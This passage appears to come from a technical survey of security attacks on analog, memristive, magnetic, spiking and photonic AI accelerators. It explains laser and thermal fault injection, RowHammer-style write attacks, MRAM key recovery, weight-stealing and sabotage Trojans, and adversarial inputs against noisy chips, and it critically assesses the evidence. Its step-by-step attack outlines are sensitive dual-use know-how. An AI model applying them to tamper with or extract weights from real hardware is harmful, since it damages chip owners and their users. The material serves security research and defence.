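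The laser spot would also cover many cells. Rahman and Burleson consider spots from 1 to 50 micrometres wide and acknowledge that an attacker could not pick out single memristors in a large array. If cells were half a micrometre apart, the smallest spot would cover about three cells and the largest nearly 8,000. The attacker would move the beam in overlapping steps and compare the results, but the reported measurements come from injecting current into one cell at a time.

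To change weights, the researchers used a more realistic memristor model and much larger currents. Injecting 10 microamperes had little effect, but 1.2 milliamperes permanently raised a cell's resistance from 138 to 336 ohms, a 143% increase that is equivalent to a 59% fall in conductance.

The two results can't be treated as one attack, because pushing 1.2 milliamperes through a 10-kilohm cell from the first experiment would take 12 volts, far more than a chip of this kind runs on. The simulation also doesn't show that a laser could produce that much current in one cell. The researchers didn't run a neural network on the damaged array, so the effect on the network's answers is unknown.

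### Laser shots at real cells

Experiments on fabricated resistive cells confirm that a laser can change them, mostly by lowering their resistance. In *Thermal Laser Attack and High Temperature Heating on HfO2-based OxRAM Cells*, Krakovinsky, Bocquet and colleagues (2017) put 14 cells into their high-resistance state and hit them with 50-nanosecond laser pulses. Resistance fell in all 14 cells, and five switched to the low-resistance state.

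The usual voltages could not switch four of those five cells back, apparently because the laser had created a thicker conducting filament (the path through the oxide that carries the current) than normal writing does. A higher voltage on the cells' transistors restored all four.

The two studies concern different mechanisms. The simulation injects a photocurrent, whereas the laser in the experiment affected the real cells only by heating them, because metal above them blocked practically all the light. Krakovinsky and colleagues had also arranged the cells so that the laser missed the transistors, where a photocurrent might have arisen. In a dense array, one laser spot could easily cause both effects, and nobody seems to have measured which would be stronger.

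Oven tests suggest that heat could set an analog weight to an intermediate value. At 520 kelvin (about 247 °C), cells in the high-resistance state were stable for three hours. Their average resistance then fell from 13 to 4 kilohms, but the cells did not fully switch. At 570 kelvin, they all switched after about 20 minutes. Krakovinsky and colleagues conclude that an attacker with good control of a laser's power and duration might leave a cell at any chosen resistance below its starting value, though they did not demonstrate this.

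In an array that stores each weight as a pair of conductances, heat would raise the lower conductance and change the other only slightly. Heating both would therefore push the weight towards zero. An attacker who heated a patch of the array would mostly erase weights, which is useful for sabotage but of little help in forcing one particular wrong answer.

Petryk, Dyka and colleagues (2021) also changed the state of resistive cells that each had a transistor, in *Evaluation of the Sensitivity of RRAM Cells to Optical Fault Injection Attacks*. A journal article on the same type of cell, *Sensitivity of HfO2-based RRAM Cells to Laser Irradiation*, reports precisely localized faults and finds that pieces of filler metal above the cells affect whether an attack succeeds. All these experiments used memory cells, not a working neural network.

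### NeuroHammer: heating a neighbour by writing

An attacker may be able to heat cells without a laser. In ordinary computer memory, repeatedly accessing one row can flip bits in neighboring rows, an attack known as RowHammer. *NeuroHammer* (Staudigl, Al Indari and colleagues, 2021) simulated a version for memristor crossbars that works through heat.

It exploits the way a crossbar without transistors writes to a cell. The controller puts the full write voltage, 1.05 V, across the chosen cell and holds all the other wires at half that voltage to limit stray currents. Cells that share a row or column with the chosen one therefore receive 0.525 V, which is normally harmless. The rest receive nothing. The attack then goes as follows:

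1. The attacker puts one cell into its low-resistance state, so that it carries as much current as possible, and sends it write pulses over and over.
2. The current heats the cell's filament, and some of the heat spreads to the neighbours.
3. Ions move much more easily in a warm filament. A neighbour on the same row or column can now switch at a lower voltage than usual.
4. Each half-voltage pulse moves the warm neighbour's ions a little further, until the cell switches.

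The simulation calculates a neighbour's temperature as

$$T = T_0 + \alpha R_{\text{th}} P$$

where $T_0$ is the surrounding temperature, $P$ is the power used by the hammered cell, $R_{\text{th}}$ is its temperature rise per unit of power, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the rise that reaches the neighbour. If the hammered cell warms by 500 degrees and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the neighbour warms by 50.

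Staudigl and colleagues hammered the middle cell of a five-by-five array. Fewer pulses were needed to flip a neighbouring cell when the pulses were longer or when the wires were closer together, over spacings from 90 down to 10 nanometres. The surrounding temperature also strongly affected the number needed. The effect of spacing is a problem for manufacturers, who want denser arrays. Smaller cells may also run hotter. *Thermal Crosstalk Analysis in RRAM Passive Crossbar Arrays* (2023) cites work in which shrinking a nickel-oxide cell from 100 to 30 nanometres raised its temperature from about 400 to 1,800 kelvin.

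All of this is simulated. The memristor model was fitted to a real device but left out random variation between cells, and the researchers planned to test the attack on a physical crossbar later. Their follow-up, *It's Getting Hot in Here* (2025), extends the simulation to arrays with a transistor in every cell and reports that the attack works there too. (The group has also simulated the consequences for a whole computer, as Semiconductor Engineering's *NeuroHammer Attacks on ReRAM-Based Memories* describes.)

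NeuroHammer treats each cell as a single bit, so its attack succeeds only when a neighbouring cell switches completely. An analog weight would start to become inaccurate earlier, during the gradual movement in the fourth step.

### Damage from the half voltage alone

*Attacking ReRAM-based Architectures using Repeated Writes* (Joardar and Chakrabarty, 2023) simulates WriteHammer, an attack in which the half voltage gradually changes the resistance of other cells without needing heat from a neighbouring cell. The affected cells don't have to be next to the hammered cell. By writing to every cell in one row, an attacker can expose every column, and therefore the whole array, to this voltage.

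The simulated array has 128 rows and columns and a write voltage of 2 V. The researchers hammered for 4 milliseconds, enough time for up to 200,000 writes at their clock speed. With pulses that raise resistance, a typical victim cell changed by only 0.15% at 25 °C, but by 6.7% at 75 °C and 30% at 100 °C. Cells that began with low resistance were far more vulnerable. At 75 °C, the resistance of the most sensitive cell rose almost 3.5-fold, while a cell already at maximum resistance did not change. Since low resistance means high conductance, such pulses would do the most damage to the largest weights.

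Staudigl and colleagues tested NeuroHammer with different pulse lengths and wire spacings in surroundings at 300 kelvin (27 °C), although Joardar and Chakrabarty dismiss the attack as impractical because they say it needs temperatures above 100 °C. The comparison in the WriteHammer paper doesn't rule NeuroHammer out either, because it models electrical coupling between wires, whereas NeuroHammer depends on heat passing between cells.

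Both attacks require write access, which limits them more than temperature does. A camera chip that only runs a fixed network reads its weights constantly but rarely writes them, and reading uses a lower voltage and does not use the half-voltage scheme. The attacks make more sense on a chip that learns during use or that several customers share.

Heat from another customer's work may cause only temporary damage. The attacker in *PHANTOM* runs a power-hungry network on their own part of a shared chip to warm the rest. Bommana and colleagues model a cell's high conductance as a function of its present temperature. In their model, it halves as the temperature rises from 300 to 400 kelvin and recovers when the chip cools. This is based partly on an experiment with a fabricated 32-by-32 array, in which the ratio between high and low conductance fell by 40% over that range. Enough heat for long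 enough would still make the change permanent, as it did in the oven.

### Disturbing a write to magnetic memory

Sapui's experiment is the best hardware demonstration that a brief electrical disturbance can leave a lasting error, but it involved encryption keys, not network weights. He connected a commercial MRAM chip to a board that encrypted data with AES. The chip stored the round keys, which AES derives from the main key and uses one after another.

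An MRAM cell stores a bit in the relative direction of two magnetic layers, and a write uses a current to turn one of them. If the supply voltage drops at the critical moment, the layer may not turn. Sapui lowered the chip's supply voltage by 350 to 700 millivolts for 10 to 80 nanoseconds. The vulnerable period lasted 40 to 60 nanoseconds and was centred about 120 nanoseconds after the start of a write.

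Changes from 0 to 1 failed up to 55–70% of the time, compared with 20–35% for changes from 1 to 0. Forty-two of 50 attempts to plant a persistent fault succeeded, and most of them damaged one to three bits in a single byte.

The fault helps reveal the key because it is the same in every encryption. The attacker encrypts the same messages with the correct key and with the damaged one, which gives pairs of ciphertexts. They then try all 256 possible values for one byte of the last round key and use each to undo the last step of the encryption. The difference between the two results is the same for every pair when the value is right, but varies when it is wrong. In theory, three pairs are nearly always enough to identify the byte.

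With the real faults, 12 pairs gave the right value for a key byte about 95% of the time. AES-128 has 16 key bytes, so 12 pairs would recover the whole key only 44% of the time (0.95^16). With 17 pairs, the right value ranked first in more than 99% of trials. Sapui concludes that 12 to 17 pairs are enough to recover the full key.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with his description of the attack, in which a fault in one byte of the second-to-last round key changes only one byte of the ciphertext. The pairs would then contain no information about the other 15 bytes. Recovering all 16 would take faults in 16 places and roughly 200 to 270 pairs. That is still a small number, and once each fault is in place, the attacker can collect the pairs at their own pace. With a transient fault, they would have to disturb the chip again for every ciphertext.

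The set-up also made the attack easier. A trigger signal marked the start of each write, and a component added to the memory's supply line kept the disturbance from crashing the processor.

Sapui argues that the same method could corrupt weights in MRAM. This is plausible but untested. The attack would work only while the chip was writing weights, for instance during a model update. Many analog arrays check and correct each cell as they write, as Syed and colleagues did, which would usually repair a failed write immediately. The attacker would then have to disturb the checking as well. Sapui notes, however, that small AI devices often leave out such checks to save time and power.

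### Attacks that resemble ageing

Weights also change without an attacker. Each read of a memristor slightly changes its resistance, even at the low voltage used for reading, and the changes add up. Engineers call this read disturbance. Diware, Yaldagard and colleagues (2024) report in *Dynamic Detection and Mitigation of Read-disturb for Accurate Memristor-based Neural Networks* that earlier measurements on real devices showed that it affects only cells in the high-resistance state and lowers their resistance. Column currents therefore slowly rise as the network runs.

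The researchers simulated the effect on several networks, using models based on those measurements. On a set of handwritten letters and digits, accuracy was 33% with a conventional design and 66% with one that detected the disturbance and adjusted its ADCs to compensate. The second design used 2.2% more energy and 23.6% more area.

Diware and colleagues studied reliability, but an attacker could try to speed up this wear. Inputs of 1 disturb cells most, so an attacker who can send queries might choose inputs that repeatedly read the same vulnerable cells. The detector monitors only the column in each array that wears fastest on ordinary test data, so an attacker using unusual inputs might wear out a different column without triggering it.

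Natural changes and attacks can look very similar in individual cells:

| Cause | Cells most affected | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in phase-change memory | Cells with a large drift exponent | Falls |
| Read disturbance | High-resistance cells that are read often | Rises |
| Laser heating of resistive cells | High-resistance cells under the beam | Rises |
| NeuroHammer | High-resistance neighbours of the hammered cell | Rises |
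| WriteHammer with resistance-raising pulses | Low-resistance cells | Falls |

Laser heating and read disturbance both raise the conductance of high-resistance cells, so a moderate laser attack could be mistaken for heavy use. A strong laser attack might leave a cell that cannot be switched back, but worn-out cells can also get stuck. In WriteHammer, the attacker can mix in pulses of the opposite polarity to make the attack harder to notice. This weakens the attack, and equal numbers of pulses of each polarity nearly cancel it.

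Sorrentino and colleagues discuss ageing, loss of stored values and the effects of access patterns alongside NeuroHammer, but note that these effects are not always strictly attacks. The physics may be the same whether or not someone causes them on purpose.

The location and speed of the changes are better clues to their cause than their direction. Drift affects a whole phase-change array and slows down over time, whereas a laser immediately changes one patch and NeuroHammer damages the cells around a single point. To see these patterns, the owner would have to read individual cells and compare them with earlier readings. An owner who notices only that accuracy has fallen will probably reprogram the array, which repairs most of the damage but destroys the evidence.

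## Malicious changes made during design and manufacture

A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change that someone in the supply chain makes to a chip. It usually consists of a trigger and a payload. The trigger is a circuit that detects a rare condition, such as a particular pattern of pixels. The chip works normally until the trigger fires and activates the payload, a circuit that does harm, for example by corrupting results or leaking data.

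Some malicious changes have no trigger. If someone at the factory makes an insulating layer slightly too thin, the change is present in every computation.

Most chip companies do not own a factory. They buy ready-made circuit blocks from other firms, add their own design, turn the result into a layout (the geometric pattern of transistors and wires) and send it to a foundry, which makes the chip. *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices* (Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues, 2023) describes ways to tamper with the chip at each stage. A supplier can sell a malicious block. A rogue engineer can alter the design code, though later checks may catch this. Someone can add circuits to the empty spaces in a finished layout, and the foundry can do the same once it has worked out which wires to tap.

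The person who inserts a Trojan does not need to know the weights, which usually reach the chip later. An accomplice who knows the trigger can buy the finished product and activate it. Loading the weights in a secure building therefore doesn't help if the chip is already compromised. (Someone who trains the model can also choose weights that leak, without changing the chip at all.)

### Whether analog chips hide Trojans better

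Sorrentino and colleagues argue that variability, drift and noise can mask a Trojan in analog hardware. Even untampered analog chips differ slightly, so testers have to accept any output within some tolerance. A malicious change that keeps the outputs within that tolerance will pass.

Good design can keep variation in outputs from affecting accuracy much. In *Measurement-driven neural-network training for integrated magnetic tunnel junction arrays*, Borders, Madhavan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to cope with the measured variation of magnetic memory cells and tested them on 36 fabricated chips. The average error on handwritten digits was within 2% of the software version's. A tester could therefore set a fairly tight limit on accuracy, even where individual currents vary more.

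Choosing a tolerance is still difficult. *Security Protection for Magnetic Tunnel Junction* (2017) proposes a self-test that sends known data through an array of magnetic cells and checks the output. With a tolerance of 1%, the test caught every tampered array but rejected 50% to 95% of the healthy arrays in three data sets. With a tolerance of 25%, it missed 35% of the tampered arrays and still rejected 65% of the healthy arrays in the worst data set.

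Statistics can expose a deviation that is too small to see in one reading. Suppose a column's current varies between honest chips with a standard deviation of 2%, and a malicious change lowers it by 0.5%. The average over $n$ chips has a standard error of

$$\frac{2\%}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 400 chips, the uncertainty is 0.1%, so the malicious shift is five times as large. A tester with only one chip can instead average over many columns and inputs.

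The tester also needs to know what the average should be. If the foundry altered every chip in the same way, comparing them won't reveal the change. The tester then needs either a chip known to be clean, called a golden chip, or a simulation accurate to better than 0.5%, which is difficult to achieve for an analog circuit. Comparing columns within a chip reveals a change to one column, but not a change to all of them.

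The tolerance argument also applies mainly to permanent changes. A dormant Trojan may not change the outputs at all, on any kind of chip. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, altered an average of 0.03% of the neurons in one layer of seven-layer image networks. The networks handled the test data normally but gave the attacker's chosen answer when a rare trigger appeared, so the Trojan stayed hidden without analog noise.

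To find a dormant Trojan, a tester has to look for physical traces such as extra area or power use. Noise in an analog chip can obscure these traces, as can ordinary variation in a digital chip. Some automatic tools work less well on analog circuits. According to Wu and colleagues, one such tool, UCI, analyses switching activity and mainly suits digital Trojans. Another tool, FANCI, looks for nearly unused wires in the design code, so it would miss a circuit added to the layout of either an analog or a digital chip.

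Small permanent changes are therefore probably somewhat harder to detect in analog hardware than in digital hardware, but the difference is much smaller for triggered changes. Nobody seems to have tested this by putting the same Trojan into fabricated analog and digital chips, and Sorrentino and colleagues note that detection benchmarks are scarce.

### Thinner insulation in magnetic cells

*S-Tune* (Chowdhury, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) simulates an attack in which a factory insider permanently alters magnetic memory cells. Each cell has an insulating oxide layer, normally 1 nanometre thick, between two magnetic layers. Thinning the oxide lets more current through. If the current used to read the cell is strong enough to reverse the magnetisation of one of the magnetic layers, reading the cell flips its bit. The insider keeps the total variation in the cells' dimensions below 10%, because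 tests might detect a larger variation.

The researchers then flipped 0.05% of the weights in a simulated network that recognises handwritten digits. The overall error rate rose only from 58% to 60%, but the effect differed between digits:

| Digit | Error before the flips | Error after the flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 57% |
| 4 | 64% | 86% |
| 5 | 100% | 86% |
| 6 | 60% | 20% |
| 9 | 0% | 11% |

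Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that an attacker could use this to affect some digits more than others, but their evidence is thin. They used only 100 test images, and the percentages imply that the increase for the digit 4 came from three of 14 images. The network was also wrong more than half the time before the attack. The experiment doesn't show that an attacker could choose a digit in advance and make the network fail on it.

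It is also unclear how the factory change would produce these particular flips. The proposed attack alters the oxide across the whole wafer, but the simulation flips bits in a single row of the crossbar. According to the abstract, the attacker needs no access to the circuit design, but in the threat model they know which weights matter most. In the simulation, the oxide is safe only if it is thicker than 1.05 or 1.1 nanometres, depending on the direction of the flip, so an unaltered 1-nanometre cell would already be at risk. Chowdhury and colleagues plan to fabricate maliciously altered cells, which would show whether the flips happen.

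### A Trojan that silences the converters

Wu and colleagues designed a Trojan that steals weights from an analog array. As explained earlier, total power reveals only the sum of the conductances in each row. The Trojan gets around this by switching off the ADCs that the attacker doesn't want to measure:

1. The attacker sends an image containing a code, which is a particular combination of pixels. The trigger circuit taps the array's input lines and recognises it.
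2. The payload diverts column currents into a short circuit before they reach their ADCs. Only one ADC keeps working.
3. The attacker sends an image with one dark pixel, which activates a single row. The working ADC now receives current from a single cell and turns it into pulses whose rate depends on the current.
4. The attacker records the chip's total supply current, preferably at 10 billion samples a second or more. A Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies, reveals the pulse rate.
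5. The attacker looks up that rate in a library of reference recordings to find the conductance, and so the weight.
6. Sending the code again turns the Trojan off. A different code selects a different ADC.

If the attacker drives row $i$ with a voltage $V$, the power is roughly

$$P_i = P_0 + \sum_j f(G_{ij}V)$$

where $f$ is the power an ADC uses for a given current and $P_0$ is the power of everything else. With every ADC running, the attacker sees the whole sum. Silencing all of them except the one for column $k$ leaves $P_0 + f(G_{ik}V)$, which depends on one unknown weight.

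In the earlier two-by-two crossbar, putting 0.2 V on the first row sends 10 microamperes down the first column and 2 down the second. Even if the attacker can pick out both pulse rates, they cannot tell which column produced which rate. With the second ADC silent, only the pulses for 10 microamperes remain. Silencing ADCs is most useful on chips where many run at once, such as the IBM design with one per column.

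All the evidence comes from simulation. The network had 400 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and classified digits with about 93% accuracy. Wu and colleagues modelled four kinds of memory, accounting for variation between cells, and simulated the ADCs and the Trojan in 65-nanometre technology with added noise. They report recovering over 90% of the weights with each kind of memory.

That figure depends on the ADC's resolution. For one ferroelectric memory, two more bits raised the share of weights recovered from 64.1% to 97.1%. The missing weights produced too little current to make the ADC pulse, so the attack assigned them the lowest conductance. With 5-bit ADCs, the copied network's accuracy was always within 2.65% of the original's.

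The simulation provides little evidence about deep networks. The first table of weights has 400 × 100 = 40,000 entries and the second has 1,000, so an attack that recovered only the first table would still get 97.6% of the weights. Wu and colleagues leave more complex models to future work.

They limited the extra area to 0.5% to make the Trojan hard to find with generated test patterns. While the Trojan was dormant, the signal-to-noise ratio of the chip's power trace differed from a clean chip's by less than 1.75 decibels. They treat this difference as negligible, but 1.75 decibels is a factor of about 1.5, which a tester might notice by comparing the chip with one known to be clean.

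False triggers could also reveal the Trojan. With a code of 50 to 75 bits, about one in 1,000 random test images activated a Trojan by accident. At that rate, a camera that processes 30 images a second would trigger it about once every half minute. Because the trigger works as a toggle, the affected ADC would then stay off until the same code appeared again, and the owner might notice the wrong answers. Real images might match the code less often than the test images did. A longer code would reduce the risk but need more transistors.

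### A neuron that never stops firing

*Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) describes a Trojan for sabotage that fits into the area of one neuron. The attacker is a company that sells spiking hardware and trains the customer's network in its cloud, so it knows the network and controls the software that assigns each neuron to a place on the chip.

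The company first simulates a fault in every neuron to find one whose failure does the most damage, then assigns that neuron to the spot with the Trojan. A small circuit there compares the neuron's latest spikes with a stored pattern. When they match, the Trojan's payload makes the neuron fire continuously, whatever its input. The extra spikes spread through the later layers and change the network's answer.

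One neuron can be enough to ruin a network. These are the worst results in software simulation for a neuron in a hidden layer, which is harder to inspect than the small output layer:

| Task | Neurons | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with one neuron always firing | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,790 | 98.2% | 8.9% | 10% |
| Hand gestures | 25,099 | 86.4% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Spoken digits | 404 | 76.6% | 5.2% | 5% |

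The attacker still needs an input that makes the chosen neuron produce the secret pattern. Raptis and colleagues start with a random input and repeatedly adjust it to bring the neuron's output closer to the pattern, much as model inversion adjusts an image. For the gesture network, the pattern was five spikes alternating with five silences. The calculation took about two minutes and produced an input lasting 15 milliseconds. None of the 1,341 recordings in the gesture data set produced the pattern by accident.

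In the analog version of the payload, a switch short-circuits one transistor in the neuron. As a result, a feedback current flows constantly instead of only around each spike, and it keeps recharging the neuron's capacitor. Raptis and colleagues showed this only in a simulation of a single neuron.

The hardware test used a digital spiking network on an FPGA, trained to recognise the four suits of playing cards. Once triggered, the Trojan reduced accuracy from 85% to 25% by making the network classify every input as "Hearts". It added 62 lookup tables (the FPGA's basic logic elements) to the original 44,704, an increase of 0.14%, and raised power use by 1 milliwatt (0.03%). The test shows that such a Trojan can be small and effective in digital hardware, but not how hard it would be to detect in an analog chip.

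Raptis and colleagues consider it impossible to test every trigger. They count about 18.3 million inputs for the digit network and a pattern of ten time steps. Calculating those inputs would take one computer about 70 years at two minutes each, while playing them to the chip would take only about three days at 15 milliseconds each. But if a neuron must rest for one step after each spike, as the example pattern suggests, only 144 of the 1,024 possible ten-step patterns can occur. Calculating the remaining inputs would take one computer about ten years, or 100 computers five or six weeks. A longer pattern would make exhaustive testing impractical again.

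The customer can't detect this Trojan by comparing power measurements with those of a golden chip, because they don't have one. Taking the chip apart might reveal one neuron that differs from its neighbours, but the attacker can copy the Trojan's layout into every core and enable only one copy. Raptis and colleagues see more promise in better test generation and in filters that reject unusual inputs. A filter might catch the trigger, which looks nothing like an ordinary gesture, but it would have to avoid rejecting too many genuine inputs.

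### Trojans in optical accelerators

In an optical network, an electronic controller sets the phases by applying a voltage to the heater or diode at each interferometer. A Trojan in the controller therefore needs no optical parts. It can change a voltage, which changes the phase and sends light to the wrong output.

Göhring de Magalhães, Nicolescu and Nikdast (2023), in *Integrated Photonic AI Accelerators Under Hardware Security Attacks*, simulated several such disturbances and found changes in both the power and the phase of the light that leaves the mesh. The same team's *SerIOS* (2023) gives figures for a mesh with 12 interferometers and four outputs. Converted from decibels, the power at each output under attack was the following share of its normal value:

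| Attack | Output E | Output F | Output G | Output H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black hole: one node discards its light | 53% | 134% | 175% | 100% |
| Sinkhole: light goes to one target | 41% | 52% | 30% | 283% |
| Flooding: constant extra input | 94% | 127% | 100% | 88% |
| Rerouting: altered phase settings | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Heating by a neighbouring circuit | 118% | 103% | 67% | 102% |

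The changes are large, but the exact values may be unreliable. In the sinkhole attack, the total power leaving the mesh rises by about two-thirds, although redirecting light cannot add power. The black hole attack should lose light, but it raises the total by 9%.

Neither paper measures how these attacks affect a network's answers, but Göhring de Magalhães and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which phase errors reduced accuracy by up to 70%. A Trojan in the controller could reach every phase, unlike the heating attack that Nishida and colleagues simulated. Which phase would be the most damaging to change would still depend on the trained weights.

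The proposed protection is a separate digital circuit that checks the mesh for changes in behaviour. When the system starts, the circuit applies a few known inputs and phase settings and stores the outputs. It repeats these tests at intervals and raises an alarm if an output differs by more than a set threshold. The circuit detected every attack in simulations of several optical switches and neural networks with Trojans that became active at random times.

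The team also built the checking circuit on an FPGA. It takes up about 16% of the digital logic in a system that includes a small processor, and 52% if the only other part is the controller. It uses about 0.2 watts for meshes with four inputs and 0.44 watts for one with nine inputs and 36 interferometers. The team reports that a full check of the four-input mesh takes 228 nanoseconds, although their formula gives less than half of that. Both times are short enough to run checks often.

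The paper does not report a false-alarm rate. It says ordinary temperature changes can set off the alarm and suggests adding optical temperature sensors. The check also doesn't identify which interferometer is at fault.

A more basic problem is that the stored outputs come from the chip being checked. If a Trojan is already active when the system starts, its effects become part of the baseline. The checks would also miss a Trojan that acts only between them, or one in the controller that detects the test settings and behaves normally during the test.

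## Adversarial inputs and whether analog noise stops them

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small, calculated change that makes a network answer wrongly. Changing the picture in front of a camera can be enough, so the attacker doesn't have to open the chip, disturb its power supply or tamper with it at the factory. The weakness comes from the trained network, so digital chips have it too, but several research groups argue that analog chips are less vulnerable because their noise interferes with the attack.

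### Why small changes work

Attackers usually start from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. For each pixel, they calculate how quickly the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter. These rates together are the gradient. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

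$$r = \epsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_u \mathcal{L})$$

Suppose a one-layer network compares two categories using 784 pixels, and every pixel has a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 in the comparison. Changing each pixel by 0.02 in the right direction shifts the result by 784 × 0.1 × 0.02, or about 1.57. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel and typically shift it by only 0.06. A network can therefore classify a grainy picture correctly and still misclassify one with calculated changes that are no larger.

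In the same example, if the attacker gets the direction right for a share $p$ of the pixels, the average shift is $2p - 1$ times the full one. Getting 95% right gives 90% of the effect, and getting 75% right gives half. Noise therefore has to distort the gradient quite badly before it offers much protection.

### The argument for protection

Some argue that analog noise stops adversarial inputs because attackers need an accurate model of the target to calculate the gradient, and noise and variation between devices prevent them from getting one. The conclusion is that inputs designed on another copy of the network will fail on the chip.

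Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) argued early on, in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, that analog imperfections in crossbars of non-volatile memory can help them resist adversarial inputs. According to the closely related *Robustness Hidden in Plain Sight*, the crossbar's inexact arithmetic makes the exact gradient harder to calculate. Lu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlikely Hero*, extend the idea to optical networks and call the networks' imperfections a "built-in defender".

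The first step is only partly true. Some attacks work without calculating a gradient, by trying changes to the input, checking the network's output and keeping the changes that help. Others use an imperfect copy of the network. Qaiss and colleagues extracted an approximate copy of a small digital network, and it was as useful for designing adversarial inputs as an exact copy.

An attack can also fail because its method is poor. In spiking networks, an attack's success depends heavily on which smooth approximation of firing the attacker uses. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) presents a more effective attack that adjusts this approximation as it runs. A network that resists attacks using a crude approximation may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks using a better one.

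The second step treats all analog errors alike, but an attacker who has the chip can measure its programming error, predict the errors from wire resistance and average out the read noise.

Access to the chip should help an attacker a great deal. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) describes an earlier crossbar study in which analog hardware gave substantial protection against attackers who were unaware of the hardware. Much of that protection disappeared when attackers could use the crossbar to design their inputs.

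### IBM's test on a phase-change chip

Lammie and colleagues were the first to use a fabricated analog in-memory computing chip to test whether analog noise protects against adversarial inputs. They ran a ResNet, a common image-recognition network, on IBM's HERMES chip, which has 64 cores and can store about 4.2 million weights. The network classified images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten categories.

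The researchers chose three attacks that work in different ways:

- PGD (projected gradient descent) takes repeated small steps along the gradient and keeps the total change within a limit.
- Square changes square patches of the picture at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs no gradient.
- OnePixel changes a tiny part of the picture, as little as one pixel, and also needs no gradient.

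They compared five platforms. The last column shows which platform they used to design the attacks in the main test:

| Platform | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Attacks designed on |
|---|---|---|
| Original network in software | 88.42% | Itself |
| Network retrained with added noise, in software | 87.80% | Itself |
| Simulated digital accelerator with 4-bit weights | 86.56% | Itself |
| Simulated model of the analog chip | 84.85% | Itself |
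| Analog chip | 84.31% | Simulated model of the chip |

The chip's accuracy was 4.11 percentage points below the original network's. A plain count of wrong answers would mix up these ordinary mistakes with successful attacks, so the researchers counted only pictures that the platform classified correctly before the attack:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{pictures classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it}}{\text{pictures classified correctly before the attack}}$$

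This measure barely depends on a network's accuracy. While the software network's accuracy rose from 64% to 88% during training, PGD's success rate stayed between 85% and 87%. But a noisy chip can classify a borderline picture correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, even without an attack. The measure includes some of these errors as successful attacks, so it slightly understates the chip's robustness.

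The researchers varied the strength of each attack and the number of rounds. They inspected the altered pictures to keep the attacks weak enough that a person would still give the original label.

All three attacks succeeded least often on the analog chip. The original software network was the easiest to fool, followed by the retrained network and then the digital accelerator. Some of the protection therefore comes from training, and a digital chip can have that part too. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) supports this. Training with simulated device errors significantly improved robustness, even with limited knowledge of the errors that would occur in use.

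### Larger networks, in simulation only

RoBERTa, the language model in the study, has about 125 million parameters, roughly 30 times what the chip can hold, so Lammie and colleagues ran it only on a simulated chip. It had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The simulated analog version was again the hardest to fool, but its accuracy on ordinary sentences was 81.96%, compared with 86.20% for the original.

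Attacks on text are difficult to judge because changing one word can change the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, Poirot replies "no" in the original sentence, which contradicts a second sentence saying that he agreed. The attack replaces "no" with "mage", which arguably removes the contradiction, so a network that changes its answer may be correct. The software that compared the two versions still gave them a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. Such examples affect every platform, but they make the success rates less meaningful.

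The researchers also simulated a larger image network that identifies 10,000 species of plants and animals. The analog model was again the most robust, and its accuracy fell from 60.09% to 57.66%.

### Which noise helped

Lammie and colleagues simulated one kind of noise at a time to find the source of the protection. They adjusted each kind so that it lowered the network's accuracy by the same five percentage points, because otherwise the largest noise would have looked the most protective.

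Noise added at the foot of the columns made the network harder to fool than noise in the weights. An error $\delta_{ij}$ in a weight reaches the column multiplied by the input:

$$\text{error in column } j = \sum_i \delta_{ij} V_i$$

Weight noise adds no error on rows that carry no voltage, and its error grows with the voltage on a row. Output noise adds an error of the same typical size whatever the input. Lammie and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why robustness differed between the simulations, but they do not test the explanation. The chip has both kinds of noise, and its robustness fell between the two simulated extremes.

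Part of the output noise in the paper's model may not be random. The model treats small errors from wire resistance and stray currents as random noise at the output, although these errors are predictable on a real chip. The paper does not estimate how much protection would remain against an attacker who accounted for them.

Noise that stayed fixed protected the network just as well as noise that changed with every calculation, which is harder to explain. A chip with fixed errors is a slightly different network with its own gradient, and an attacker who knows the errors should be able to calculate that gradient exactly. The simulated attacks may not have taken the fixed errors into account. Alternatively, errors large enough to lower accuracy by five points may make a network respond less to small changes of any kind, including malicious ones.

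Accuracy tends to fall as protection rises. In a simulation of drift, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 83.7% after a day and 80.9% after a week, while the network generally became harder to fool. Lammie and colleagues point out that a buyer who already wants an analog chip for its energy savings gets the protection without extra hardware. But the chip also makes more mistakes when nobody is attacking it.

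### Giving the attacker the chip

In the main test, attacks on the chip were designed using a simulation of it, while attacks on every other platform were designed on the platform itself. Some of the chip's apparent robustness could therefore have come from differences between the simulation and the real device. Those differences were probably small, since attacks worked about as well on the simulated chip as on the real one.

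Lammie and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which the attacker has full access to the chip. For PGD, it works like this:

1. Send 2,000 random inputs through each crossbar and record the outputs. Then find the weights that best explain them:

$$\hat{G} = \arg\min_{G} \sum_b \lVert G x_b - \tilde y_b \rVert_2$$

2. Run a picture on the chip, recording the inputs to every layer and the final output.
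3. Put the estimated weights and the recordings into a software copy of the network, and calculate the gradient there.
4. Change the picture slightly and repeat.

The researchers tried this on 1,000 pictures, 100 from each category. They also gave OnePixel, which needs only the final outputs, access to the chip. Inputs designed using the chip fooled it more often than those designed using the simulation, which is consistent with the objection about access. But these inputs still succeeded less often than equivalent attacks on the digital accelerator.

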